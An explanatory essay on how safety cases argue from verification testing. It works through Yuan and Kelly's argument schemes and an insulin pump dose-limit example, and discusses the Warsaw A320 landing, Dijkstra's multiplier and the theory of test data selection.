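# The argument from verification testing in safety cases: how to build it and how to question it

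## Background: safety cases, test evidence and argument schemes

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, railway signalling, offshore platforms, military aircraft and medical devices. When the system runs on software, much of the evidence comes from tests. These tests check the system against its safety specification, the written statement of what it must do, or never do, to keep known hazards under control. The engineers run the system, find no violation of the specification, and conclude that the system meets it. Yuan and Kelly's *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (2011) presents this reasoning as a standard pattern, the argument from verification testing, and lists the questions a critic should ask about it.

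Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, define a safety case as "a documented body of evidence" that gives a "convincing and valid argument" that a system is adequately safe "for a given application ...". An adequately safe system may still carry some risk, and a case for a pump at a hospital bedside does not cover the same pump worn on a belt. They distinguish claims about the system, the evidence, and the argument that links the two. The argument may be deterministic (a proof, or an exhaustive test of some logic), probabilistic (a failure rate estimated from trials) or qualitative (the staff had the right skills and followed the rules).

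*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the use of safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases were meant to make the operator of a dangerous installation argue explicitly that it is safe.

The developer or operator writes the safety case, and someone with the power to reject it judges it. In Britain, a gas transporter may not convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its safety case. In Australia, an offshore operator needs a case in force for each stage of a facility's life, from construction to decommissioning. Both examples come from *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) wrote for authors and reviewers in any industry. *Computer-assisted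 safety argument review* describes the judging as an exchange between a proposer, typically the system engineer, who asserts and defends the argument, and an assessor, for instance an independent one acting for the certification authority, who attacks it. The proposer's colleagues hold informal reviews early and often. The authority typically has to accept the case at the end of the design stage, before anyone builds the system, and may review it again before the system enters service.

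Showing that software is safe can be expensive. Bishop and Bloomfield cite the protection system of the Darlington reactor in Canada, whose software took around 50 person-years to assess, probably more than it took to develop. The delay to the reactor's start-up cost many millions of dollars. They blame much of such expense on teams that treat the safety case as an accessory and add it at the end. In their method, the safety case is a "living document" that records the planned test coverage early on and the coverage achieved later.

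### The insulin pump

Yuan and Kelly illustrate their patterns of reasoning with a portable insulin pump from Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*. People with diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that metabolises sugar, and most inject it a few times a day, whereas the pump supplies it continuously. *An insulin pump control system* (2010), an overview accompanying the textbook, describes the hardware. A sensor measures the blood's electrical conductivity, and the controller uses this to work out the sugar level and then the dose. It then sends electrical pulses to a miniature pump, which delivers one unit of insulin per pulse through a permanently attached needle. In the version on the University of St Andrews' *The insulin pump for diabetics* page, the system takes a reading every ten minutes and computes a dose if the level is above a certain value and rising. It sounds an alarm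 if the level is abnormally low.

Hazard analysis of this design identifies eight hazards: insulin overdose, insulin underdose, an exhausted battery, electrical interference with other medical equipment, parts breaking off in the body, infection, poor contact of the sensor or actuator, and allergic reactions. Overdose is the most urgent because too much insulin lowers blood sugar and deprives the brain of it, causing confusion, then coma and death. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the kidneys and eyes over the long term but is not normally dangerous within hours. One defence against overdose is a limit on any single dose, which Yuan and Kelly call maxDose.

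Sommerville's pump is a teaching example, but American manufacturers of real pumps face the same task. In its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends what information they should submit before marketing an infusion pump. The accompanying Federal Register notice (2014) presents a safety assurance case as one way to improve the safety of new or modified pumps. It also reports that FDA analyses found manufacturers could have corrected many of the pumps' design problems during verification and validation. The guidance describes pumps for health care facilities, but the FDA also lists it among the documents it used to review an insulin pump for home use. That pump's largest single dose is 25 units, which gives an idea of a realistic value for maxDose.

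### Following a process and arguing for a product

Many standards for safety-critical software instead require developers to determine how much assurance their system needs and then apply the techniques prescribed for that level. Examples are IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and DO-178B, a 1992 standard for airborne software. This approach depends on developer and assessor both assuming that applying these techniques produces a system of the required safety.

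Yuan and Kelly reject the assumption that following a prescribed process leads to a high level of safety. They argue that nobody can demonstrate a direct causal relationship between the two, and that a team could follow the process and still leave a hazard uncontrolled. For example, the insulin pump's programmers might hold every review and file every record, and still get the conversion from conductivity to blood sugar wrong.

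The objection falls short of a case against process. Yuan and Kelly cite only one source as evidence that the assumption sometimes fails, a 1999 conference paper on the software of the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft, and a conceivable exception tells us little about how process and safety are related on average. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* accepts that prescription may work well in a stable field with long experience, but finds it inadequate where technology changes and developers need another way to reach the same goal. The objection does show that a record of the process is evidence about the work, and that someone must still argue from the work to the product. A safety case sets out that argument in writing so that an assessor can inspect it.

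A written safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had covered the hazard of a fuel leak but classed it as improbable, based on in-service data. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found the document "riddled with errors" and essentially a paperwork exercise, and he concluded that a carefully prepared case would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins discusses this alongside a criticism from Nancy Leveson, a prominent sceptic about safety cases, who argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Both criticisms apply to test evidence, because a team can easily accumulate passed tests without ever looking for one that would fail.

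### Goal Structuring Notation

The argument in a safety case can be hard to find when the case is written in continuous prose. *Safety Case Development* reports that readers of industrial safety cases invariably had to annotate and cross-reference them to extract the structure, though doing so often revealed a convincing argument.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly set out in his 1999 doctoral thesis, presents a safety argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the ways a claim breaks down into smaller ones. Circles, called solutions, refer to the evidence. Other shapes record context and assumptions. A solid-headed arrow runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and the argument is complete only when every branch ends in a circle.

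Yuan and Kelly give a small example. The rectangle at the top contains the claim "Hazard H1 cannot occur"; for the pump, H1 might be a single dose above maxDose. Below it is a strategy, argument from diverse forms of evidence, with two rectangles connected beneath it. The claim in the first is that formal analysis shows that the condition relating to H1 cannot occur. The claim in the second is that extensive testing has shown no occurrence of H1. A circle under the first refers to the analysis, and a circle under the second refers to the test records.

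The top claim is about what can happen, while the testing claim is only about what was observed during the tests. The diagram makes this gap easier to spot by placing the two claims close together, but nothing in the notation prompts anyone to look for it. Yuan and Kelly make the same complaint about existing notations in general, which they find convenient for building an argument but of little help to someone who has to challenge it.

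### Faults, failures and two kinds of testing

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a defect in the system or its specification, such as a wrong constant in the dose formula. A failure is an event in which the system does not behave as it should, such as delivering forty units when the patient needed four. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure because no reading has yet made the program execute the faulty line. Testers observe failures in a running system but have to infer the faults, so a test run without failures is compatible with any number of faults.

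The fault may also lie in the specification. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Because it is dangerous for brakes to deploy in the air, a safety feature blocked them until both wheels were on the ground. A crosswind had tilted the plane, so it landed on one wheel and the brakes did not work for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. According to Yuan and Kelly, the braking software met its specification, and the accident resulted from an error in that specification, which failed to account for a hazard nobody had discovered.

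The system at Warsaw met its specification but did not meet the needs of the people on board. Verification testing means running a system or component to check whether it meets its specification. Validation testing means running the system under its conditions of use to check whether it safely does what its users need. A verification test with one wheel on the ground would have passed the system for withholding the brakes. Only a trial that included crosswind landings, judged by someone who knew the brakes should work in them, could have exposed the error.

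Formal verification, a mathematical proof that an implementation is consistent with its specification, can cover every input, which testing usually cannot. But like testing, it takes the specification as given, so it does not check whether the specification is correct.

### Argument schemes and critical questions

Yuan and Kelly turned to informal logic, the study of reasoning as people practise it outside mathematics, to give reviewers a way to challenge arguments. *A classification system for argumentation schemes* (Walton and Macagno, 2015) describes argument schemes as stereotypical patterns of reasoning, each with its own critical questions, and traces them to Aristotle's topics. The modern lists of schemes grew out of textbooks that taught students to analyse arguments in newspapers and everyday conversation. The schemes are defeasible, meaning that the premises give a reason to accept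 the conclusion, but that reason may no longer hold if someone raises a good enough doubt. Each critical question points to a possible source of such doubt.

The philosopher Douglas Walton's scheme for argument from expert opinion shows how this works. It has two premises. A source E is an expert in a subject domain that contains some proposition A, and E asserts that A is true. The conclusion is that A may plausibly be taken to be true. Suppose an endocrinologist states that ten units of insulin in one dose would endanger a certain child. Walton asks six questions, which run roughly as follows here:

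1. Expertise: how credible is she as an expert?
2. Field: is insulin dosing for children within her field?
3. Opinion: what exactly did she assert, and does it imply the claim about this child?
4. Trustworthiness: is she personally reliable?
5. Consistency: do other experts agree?
6. Backup evidence: does her assertion rest on evidence?

An argument scheme is a template for a pattern of argument, with slots for the premises and the conclusion. Someone judging an argument with a scheme accepts the pattern as reasonable and checks whether this instance holds up. An older method is to check arguments against a catalogue of fallacies. Such catalogues have long included the appeal to authority, although it is sensible to trust an endocrinologist about insulin, and many instances of the traditional fallacies seem to be good arguments. A catalogue is also useful only after somebody has made the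 argument, whereas a writer can use a scheme to construct one.

An argument scheme does not specify how good an answer to a critical question must be. Walton's first question is how credible the expert E is, and the parties have to decide how much credibility is enough.

### The ten schemes of 2011

Walton's schemes suit many subjects, and informal logic has no ready-made list for software safety. Yuan and Kelly therefore went through the safety engineering literature, Kelly's thesis prominent in it, and proposed ten schemes. Five of them bear on test evidence:

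- Argument from verification testing goes from tests against the safety specification to the claim that the system or component meets it.
- Argument from formal verification reaches the same conclusion from a proof.
- Argument from validation testing concludes that the system is safe. In the pump example the premise is 1,000 person-hours of validation tests in which the pump operated safely.
- Argument from diverse forms of evidence combines several items that each support the same claim, as in the GSN example, and its one critical question is whether the items are independent of each other.
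- Argument from development process infers, from the use of a standard process for some activity, that the people involved carried out the activity properly.

The last of these gives process a smaller role. In the approach that Yuan and Kelly criticise, a prescribed process was the reason to trust the product. In their scheme, process supports a claim about an activity, such as that the testers did their testing properly, and the test results must support the claim about the product. Those who defend tests may also appeal to the testers' experience, in which case Walton's questions about experts apply to the testers.

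The remaining five schemes argue from hazard avoidance, functional decomposition, fault tree analysis (which computes the probability of a hazard from the probabilities of its causes), historical data and redundancy. Yuan and Kelly do not present the ten schemes as complete, and mention component reuse and developers' experience as possible bases for others. They support the schemes with worked examples and accidents such as the Nimrod crash. They did not count how often real safety cases use each scheme, or test whether the critical questions help reviewers find more errors.

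In a full safety case, arguments at lower levels support the premises of those above them. For the pump, the top-level argument uses the hazard avoidance scheme, with one premise for each of the eight hazards and the conclusion that the pump is acceptably safe to operate. The premise about overdose needs its own argument, which includes the claim that no computed dose exceeds maxDose. Verification testing provides evidence for that claim.

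## Writing the argument: specification, premise and conclusion

Yuan and Kelly give the argument from verification testing one premise, one conclusion and two critical questions:

- Premise: testing shows that X, which may be a whole system or one component, meets its safety specification.
- Conclusion: X does meet that specification.
- Critical question 1: how rigorous is the testing?
- Critical question 2: did the testers perform it properly?

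In the insulin pump example, the premise is that no dose exceeded maxDose in 400 verification tests. The conclusion is that the maximum single dose the pump computes will not exceed maxDose.

The example does not quite follow the template, which would make the premise that testing shows the pump's dose calculation meets its specification. Yuan and Kelly instead wrote a result claim, a statement of what the tests recorded. Their conclusion is a system claim, a statement about the system inferred from those results. As in the GSN example, the conclusion goes beyond what happened in the tests to cover every dose the pump will ever compute.

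### Two meanings of "shows"

The difference between the template and the example comes from the word "shows". In its strict sense, a test can show that something is so only if it is true. If an inspector says a survey showed that a bridge was sound, and the bridge then collapses under its normal load, the survey did not show that. Read this way, the premise already contains the conclusion. The argument is valid, but it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that the pump meets its specification, because they will doubt the premise for the same reason. Both critical questions then become challenges to the premise.

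In the weaker sense, tests show something when they give evidence for it. The premise can then be true while the conclusion is false, so the step between them is inductive and the writer needs to justify it. Walton's scheme for expert opinion avoids the ambiguity by using the verb "asserts". Experts can assert falsehoods, so there is a real step from the assertion of a proposition to its truth. Walton also concludes only that the proposition is plausible. Yuan and Kelly state their conclusion without qualification, although they accept that testing gives only some evidence and that engineers should weigh it together with other kinds.

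As people summarise a safety case, they can start to treat evidence of compliance as proof. For example, a test report gives evidence of compliance, someone writes in a summary that the tests "showed" compliance, and the next reader takes compliance as established.

Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, examine an argument in which this fault is less obvious. It concerns a trip system, which has to react when a reactor's temperature reaches a critical level. The argument is that the system works because it passed its tests under adequate conditions. Its premises are that the tests would have revealed any problem unless they were inadequate, and that they were adequate. Cassano and Maibaum call this potentially fallacious unless someone establishes the adequacy of the test conditions by other means. Passing the tests does not show that a faulty system could have failed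 them.

### Result claim, reason, system claim

The remedy is to write the argument in separate steps. For the pump it might read:

1. Result claim: in 400 tests of software version 3.2 on the bench rig, no computed dose exceeded maxDose.
2. Reason for generalising: the tests included every kind of situation in which version 3.2 could compute a dose above maxDose.
3. System claim: under the conditions listed in the specification, version 3.2 will not compute a dose above maxDose.

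The two critical questions now challenge different parts of the argument. Asking whether the testers performed the tests properly challenges the result claim, which would be false if the rig misread doses. Asking how rigorous the tests were challenges the reason for generalising from that result. If the system passed all 400 tests but the tests were easy, the argument fails at the second line, and evidence that the testers were careful will not repair it.

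Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, make a similar separation in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing assurance cases (safety cases and their counterparts for other properties, such as security). The writer first uses evidence to support a claim about "something measured", for instance that the team performed a requirements review. From that claim, the writer infers another about "something useful", for instance that the requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour. The writer has to justify this inference, usually by citing a theory of why the measurement is relevant to the useful claim.

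Their best illustration comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that returned from combat. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Although this seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because the counts covered only planes that had survived. The figures suggested that a plane could fly home with many holes in its fuselage, whereas planes with badly hit engines had not returned to be counted.

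The pump's testers could make the same mistake. Suppose the rig logs a dose only when a test finishes, and the software sometimes crashes just after computing a very large dose. The log will contain 400 passes and none of the crashes. A result claim that begins "in the 400 tests that finished" is less impressive, but it prompts a reviewer to ask about tests that didn't finish.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms can be used to describe the middle line. As Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra explain in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, the grounds are the facts of the case, the warrant is the general way of reasoning from them to the claim, and the backing is the basis for trusting the warrant. For the pump, the grounds are the result claim. The warrant might be that a test at the top of each range of sugar levels will reveal any excessive dose in that range. The backing might be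 a code analysis showing that, within each range, the dose only rises with the sugar level, so the largest dose must occur at the top. Without this backing, the warrant would be a guess. Bishop and colleagues, who assess safety cases professionally, report that they often find the link between evidence and claim tenuous in software cases.

### How much the reason has to prove

Bloomfield and Rushby want the reason to show that the supporting claims guarantee the conclusion. They argue that if the claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, either the step is fallacious or a supporting claim is missing. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they add that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, and that it is better to state the doubt so that people can analyse it.

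We can meet their demand in the pump's case with a little notation. The pump doses only when the sugar level is rising, so its dose depends on a series of readings rather than on one. Let X be the set of all series that the specification covers, T the set of 400 series that the team tested, and d(x) the largest dose computed for a series x.

- Result claim: d(t) ≤ maxDose for every t in T.
- Reason for generalising: if d(x) > maxDose for some x in X, then d(t) > maxDose for some t in T.
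- System claim: d(x) ≤ maxDose for every x in X.

The first two lines entail the third. If any series in X led to an excessive dose, so would some series in T, and the result claim rules that out. The doubt remains, but it is now about the second line, which is a strong claim. If the sensor distinguishes 300 sugar levels and the dose depends on the last three readings, X contains 27 million series, and the team tested 400 of them.

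Many informal logicians object to treating everyday arguments as deductions with missing premises. This approach is called "natural language deductivism", a name that began as a pejorative but that Bloomfield and Rushby have adopted with pride. On the rival view, the step can stay inductive as long as the writer qualifies it. In Toulmin's layout, the conclusion would read "presumably, no dose will exceed maxDose, unless the formula behaves differently between the tested values".

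The objection is partly right about test evidence. Few teams could defend the second line as it stands, and a team required to make every step deductive may assert it without support. Even so, the deductive version is more useful to review, because it states exactly what would have to be true for the tests to prove the system claim. A team that cannot defend the line should weaken the system claim, perhaps to one about how rarely a dose exceeds maxDose. Working out what numerical claim 400 passes can support requires statistics.

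### One failure and any number of passes

The system claim is about every dose, so a single valid test with a dose above maxDose refutes it, while passing tests prove it only if they cover every case. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, trace this point to Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture, where he said that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. They apply it to claims that a system will always provide a required output. Tests can show that each test case produced the output, but the test cases may not trigger everything the system can do. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the claim that all ravens are black, which one white raven refutes and any number of black ravens only tend to confirm.

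A recorded dose above maxDose refutes the system claim only if the test was valid. The test was not valid if the rig counted one pulse twice, or if the tester fed in a sugar level outside the range that the specification covers. The second critical question therefore applies to failures as well as to passes. A team that wants to dismiss a failure as a rig fault needs evidence of that fault, and should check whether it could also have produced some of the passes.

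The asymmetry also depends on how the claim is worded. One excessive dose refutes "no dose will exceed maxDose". If it occurred in 400 tests, it would also make "fewer than one dose in a million will exceed maxDose" very hard to believe, but would not strictly refute it. One pass is enough to establish that something can happen, such as "the alarm can sound while the pump is delivering insulin". A team should settle the wording before it runs the tests, because the tests can't refute a claim that someone softens to fit a failure.

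### Writing a requirement that a test can check

The argument works only if the specification determines what counts as a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a statement such as "the tests show the system performs correctly" depends on a written description of "correct". For a safety specification, that description begins with the hazards. Bishop and colleagues derive safety properties from hazard analysis and distinguish functions, such as shutting down a plant when its temperature exceeds 500 degrees, from invariants, such as always keeping aircraft more than two miles apart. They also allow purely descriptive properties, such as the competence of staff, which cannot be checked by running the software.

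The pump's low-sugar alarm is a function, and a tester can check it by creating the situation that should trigger it. The limit on a single dose is an invariant, which has to hold in every situation, so the tester has to look for any situation that would break it.

A first attempt at the requirement might read: "The pump shall not deliver too much insulin." Everyone would agree with it, and no test could fail it, because the developer can always reply that the dose was not too much for that patient. Here is a more precise version, with illustrative numbers:

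"In automatic mode, with the battery above 20 per cent charge and the sensor reporting between 2 and 30 millimoles of sugar per litre, the controller shall command no more than 25 units of insulin (25 pulses) in the ten minutes after each reading. This requirement controls hazard 1, insulin overdose."

| Part of the requirement | Wording | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | no more than 25 | Two testers could disagree about whether 26 is a failure. |
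| Units | units of insulin, pulses, millimoles per litre | A tester could enter sugar levels in milligrams per decilitre, where the same level is a number about 18 times as large. |
| Timing | in the ten minutes after each reading | The software could command 25 units twice, a minute apart, and count them as two doses. |
| Operating conditions | automatic mode, battery charge, sensor range | The developer could dismiss any failure as a result of unfair conditions. |
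| Trace to a hazard | hazard 1, insulin overdose | Nobody would know which requirements to revisit when the analysis of overdose changed. |

The precise version shows two omissions that the vague version hid. First, the operating conditions make the requirement testable, but they also limit when it applies. A dose of 60 units with the battery at 15 per cent would not violate it. The specification therefore needs another requirement for what happens outside those conditions, for example that the pump stops dosing and sounds its alarm. Second, the requirement permits 25 units every ten minutes, or 150 in an hour, so the specification also needs a separate limit on the running total.

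The verb in a claim also matters, because it determines which dose the claim is about. Yuan and Kelly's conclusion is about the dose the pump computes, the requirement above is about the dose the controller commands, and the patient receives the dose the needle delivers. Bishop and colleagues hold that a claim at any level of a design should refer only to things visible at that level. A tester can read the computed dose in the software's memory, count pulses at the controller's output, or measure fluid at the needle. A safety case that uses 400 computed doses to support a claim about overdose must also argue that the controller sends as many pulses as the software computed, and that each pulse delivers exactly one unit.

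### Why the conclusion stops at the specification

A precise requirement can still be the wrong one. A pump that never commands more than 25 units meets the requirement above but could still kill a child for whom ten units are dangerous. A pump that delivers nothing would also pass every test against maxDose, but it would leave its user exposed to underdose, the second hazard on the list. Yuan and Kelly therefore limit the conclusion of their scheme to "meets its safety specification", because the specification may not represent what users need.

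Their example of a specification error is the landing of the Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw in 1993, which they compress in ways that matter. They write of a single braking system that needed both wheels on the ground. The aircraft in fact had three ways of braking, each with its own condition:

- Ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, deployed if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. They also deployed if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
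- Thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, required compression on both sides, with no alternative.
- Wheel brakes did not depend on the shock absorbers at all. In their normal mode they needed the wheels on both sides to be turning fast enough.

According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the control tower had warned the crew of wind shear, an abrupt change in the wind, so the pilot approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The aircraft touched the runway so lightly that the left shock absorber did not compress, which delayed the spoilers and reversers by about nine seconds. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left gear did not register until 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after that. The remaining distance was too short to stop on the wet surface, and the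 aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The tilt that Yuan and Kelly mention explains why the right side touched first. The delay on the left was more because of the aircraft's speed, which kept much of its weight on the wings. The investigators also criticised the crew for switching off the weather radar, not reacting to a tailwind above the permitted limit, and trying to brake instead of climbing away for another attempt. Worn tyres may have made the skid worse. Yuan and Kelly therefore oversimplify when they call the accident the result of a specification error.

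Their logical point still holds after the correction. The condition on the reversers had a bound and a unit, testers could check it, and it addressed a real hazard. The system behaved as specified, keeping the reversers locked until both sides registered the load. But the designers used compression on both sides as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and for nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground without both sides being compressed. The crew could not override the lock.

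One reply is that closing this gap is the job of hazard analysis and validation, so the gap is not a fault of verification testing. Yuan and Kelly's arrangement supports this reply, because they present Warsaw under the scheme for hazard avoidance, whose first critical question is how complete the list of hazards is. Hawkins and Kelly draw a similar boundary. In their example table, testing helps show that software meets a functional safety requirement, but they use analysis and review, not testing, to show that the requirement correctly captures the one it was derived from.

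The reply is right about the division of labour, but someone must still write the other arguments. A safety case for the pump needs one argument that the eight hazards are the right ones, another that the limit of 25 units controls overdose for the patients who will wear the pump, and then the argument from testing. Bishop and colleagues take a similar position on off-the-shelf components. They argue that nobody can call such a component safe in isolation, because safety depends on where it operates, but that a supplier can justify the claim that it "does what it says on the tin". Whoever installs the component must then argue that this is enough.

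### Who has to answer a critical question

When a reviewer asks how rigorous the 400 tests were, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. An unanswered question counts against the argument if the developer has it, but if the reviewer does, the argument stands until the reviewer shows that the tests were weak.

Hawkins and Kelly propose that the developer ask, for each item of evidence, whether its type can support the claim, whether this particular item can, and whether it is trustworthy. If an answer is no, the developer must find other evidence or change the argument. If an answer is unclear, the developer may supply a further argument to clarify it. Finally, the developer must state explicitly why the evidence is sufficient.

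The software tool that accompanies Assurance 2.0 seems to have the opposite default. It treats every justification as accepted until somebody attaches a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Bloomfield and Rushby chose this default because a defeater is itself a claim, for example that a justification overlooks some possibility, so people can investigate it and confirm or refute it. The recorded outcome then helps later reviewers who have the same doubt.

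The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because the tool's default applies to a justification that someone has already written. "400 tests, no dose above maxDose" contains no justification for generalising, so a reviewer has nothing yet to defeat. The developer should therefore have to answer the scheme's two standard questions whenever a reviewer asks them, because the developer chose the tests and holds the records, and a mistake could harm the patient. A reviewer with a more particular doubt should have to state it specifically enough for someone to check, but should not have to prove that the pump will overdose anyone.

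The 2004 issue of the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which Yuan and Kelly quote, goes further. Under this standard, people should try to refute the evidence and arguments throughout the life of the system, and should document their search for counter-evidence in the safety case. Waiting for a reviewer to object would not satisfy the standard. Yuan and Kelly add that safety arguments are too often defended without anyone attacking them.

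A team cannot answer every conceivable question, so it needs a point at which to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby call this point indefeasibility. The team reaches it when it has considered doubts so thoroughly that it is confident no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. People will disagree about which doubts are credible, so the body that accepts or rejects the safety case has to decide.

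Suppose the assessor of the pump asks how rigorous the tests were, and the developer answers with the analysis of sugar ranges described above. The assessor then notices that every test began with a fully initialised pump, and suggests that the software may hold a false earlier reading just after a battery change. The assessor has not shown that this ever produces an excessive dose, but the doubt is specific and a test could settle it. The developer can run tests that begin with a battery change, show from the code that the software discards old readings at start-up, or restrict the system claim to pumps that have been running for at least twenty minutes. Hawkins and Kelly warn that a change to one claim may leave the claims above it without enough support. If the developer restricts the system claim, the claim that the pump controls overdose will no longer cover the first twenty minutes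 after each battery change, and the developer will need another argument for that period.

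## Choosing the tests when not every case can be tested

The assessor's doubt about battery changes concerned a situation that the 400 tests did not cover. A developer who settles that doubt can expect another like it. Testing every case would end such doubts, but Yuan and Kelly consider this usually impossible. They cite Edsger Dijkstra, whose standard example was a circuit that multiplies two numbers.

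### Dijkstra's multiplier

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, describes a computer at his university in Eindhoven. According to its documentation, it could multiply any two 27-bit integers. The obvious way to check this is to try every multiplication. Each integer can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2²⁷ × 2²⁷ = 2⁵⁴ pairs, or about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, the full set would take:

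1.8 × 10¹⁶ × 0.00002 seconds = 3.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 11,400 years.

Dijkstra's own figure is "more than 10 000 years". In a lecture on the same theme, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumes a slower rate of 2¹⁴ multiplications a second and gets 30,000 years.

Faster hardware has made it feasible to test every case for this circuit. At a billion tests a second, the 2⁵⁴ multiplications would take about 208 days. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit integers, an ordinary size today, and testing them all at the same rate would take about 10²² years. Each additional bit of input doubles the number of tests, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

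The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications before someone scraps it, but Dijkstra argues that we can't ignore the rest, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" relies on the circuit for whatever values a and b turn out to have. The pump's user is in the same position, since nobody can list the sugar levels that one patient will have over the next five years.

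Dijkstra concludes that testing cannot establish the multiplier's correctness as long as the tester treats it as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs. The tester can then only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. His remedy is to study how the mechanism works and reason from its structure that if certain cases come out right, the others must too. His famous remark that testing never shows the absence of bugs appears in the *Notes* as a corollary of this argument. In the lecture he hopes that such reasoning could eventually reduce the number of tests needed for software to zero, though he admits that the reasoning often becomes excessive and bugs remain.

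### How many cases the pump has

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter article about the remark, points out an exception. If a function has a finite set of inputs, one can prove it correct by trying them all. The pump's dose calculation has few enough inputs for this.

Sommerville set the pump as coursework in which students had to write a simulation of it, as *An embedded insulin pump* explains. The rules are in *The specification of the control software for an automated insulin pump*, revised in 2001/2002. The sensor reports whole numbers, normally between 1 and 35, and the controller keeps the last three. The limit on a single dose is 4 units, so maxDose is 4 here, and the limit for a day is 25. The dose depends on the latest reading:

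- Below 6, the pump gives no insulin and sounds the alarm.
- From 6 to 14, the safe band, it gives insulin only if the level is rising at least as fast as before.
- Above 14, it gives insulin if the level is rising, and one unit if the level is steady or its fall is slowing.

When the level is rising, the dose is a quarter of the latest rise, rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of one unit.

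As an illustration based on these rules, three readings with 35 possible values each give 35³ = 42,875 cases. A simulator that runs a thousand cases a second would finish them in 43 seconds, whereas 400 tests would cover less than 1 per cent of them. A team that stopped at 400 would have to explain why it had not run them all. It might have a good reason if it tested real pumps, because a pump that takes a reading every ten minutes needs at least twenty minutes for three readings, and the full set would occupy one pump for more than a year and a half. The team could then run every case on the simulator and a sample on the hardware.

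A whole day has 144 readings, which can form 35¹⁴⁴, or about 10²²², different sequences, too many for any computer to run. But a tester who examines the software's internal structure finds that, in automatic mode with plenty of insulin in the reservoir, the dose depends only on the last three readings and the total number of units given so far that day. That total is between 0 and 24 whenever the pump is still allowed to dose, so there are 42,875 × 25 = 1,071,875 cases, which the simulator can run in about 18 minutes. The team needs separate evidence, for example from a code review, that the dose depends on nothing else, because a program could keep an older reading by mistake and use it.

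The running total also exposes a fault in the specification. If the computed dose would take the day's total above 25 units, the pump must deliver whatever remains of the 25, even if that exceeds the limit on a single dose. Suppose the patient has had 20 units and the reading jumps from 8 to 32. A quarter of the rise is 6 units, which would bring the total to 26, so the pump delivers the remaining 5 units, although the single-dose limit is 4. Such a jump is unlikely in a real patient, but a failing sensor could report one.

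A team that ran all 42,875 combinations of readings with the total at zero would never see this fault, because it would have tested only one of the 25 totals. Of the 1,071,875 cases, at least 5,320, or about one in 200, produce a dose above 4 units if the program rounds halves up. A team that picked 400 cases at random would have up to a 14 per cent chance of missing all of these. A tester who suspected that the two limits might conflict would need only one test to find the fault.

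### Why no general method finds the right tests

In the deductive version of the pump argument, the reason for generalising was that if any series of readings led to an excessive dose, one of the tested series would too. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart investigated when a tester is justified in giving such a reason, and proved that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors.

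Their theorem is about rules for choosing a set of tests. They call a rule reliable if the sets that follow it either all pass or all reveal a failure. They call a rule valid if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one set that follows the rule reveals a failure. If a rule is both reliable and valid, and one set that follows it passes, then the program is correct. This is because if the program were wrong, some set would reveal a failure since the rule is valid, and then every set would since the rule is reliable, including the one that passed.

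In the pump example, a rule can have one property without the other. "Start every test with the total at zero" is reliable with respect to the single-dose limit, because all such tests pass, but it is not valid, because none of them can reveal the conflict between the two limits. "Pick any 400 cases" is valid, because some selections reveal the conflict, but it is not reliable, because others miss it. Whether a rule has these properties depends on the faults in the program, which the tester does not know. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledge that the theorem is useful in practice only if someone can show that a test is reliable.

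In 1976 William Howden proved that no general procedure can produce, for every program and the function it is supposed to compute, a finite set of tests certain to reveal a failure if the program is wrong. Such a procedure would also let us determine whether any two programs always give the same output, because we could run both on the chosen inputs and compare the results. Logicians already knew that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

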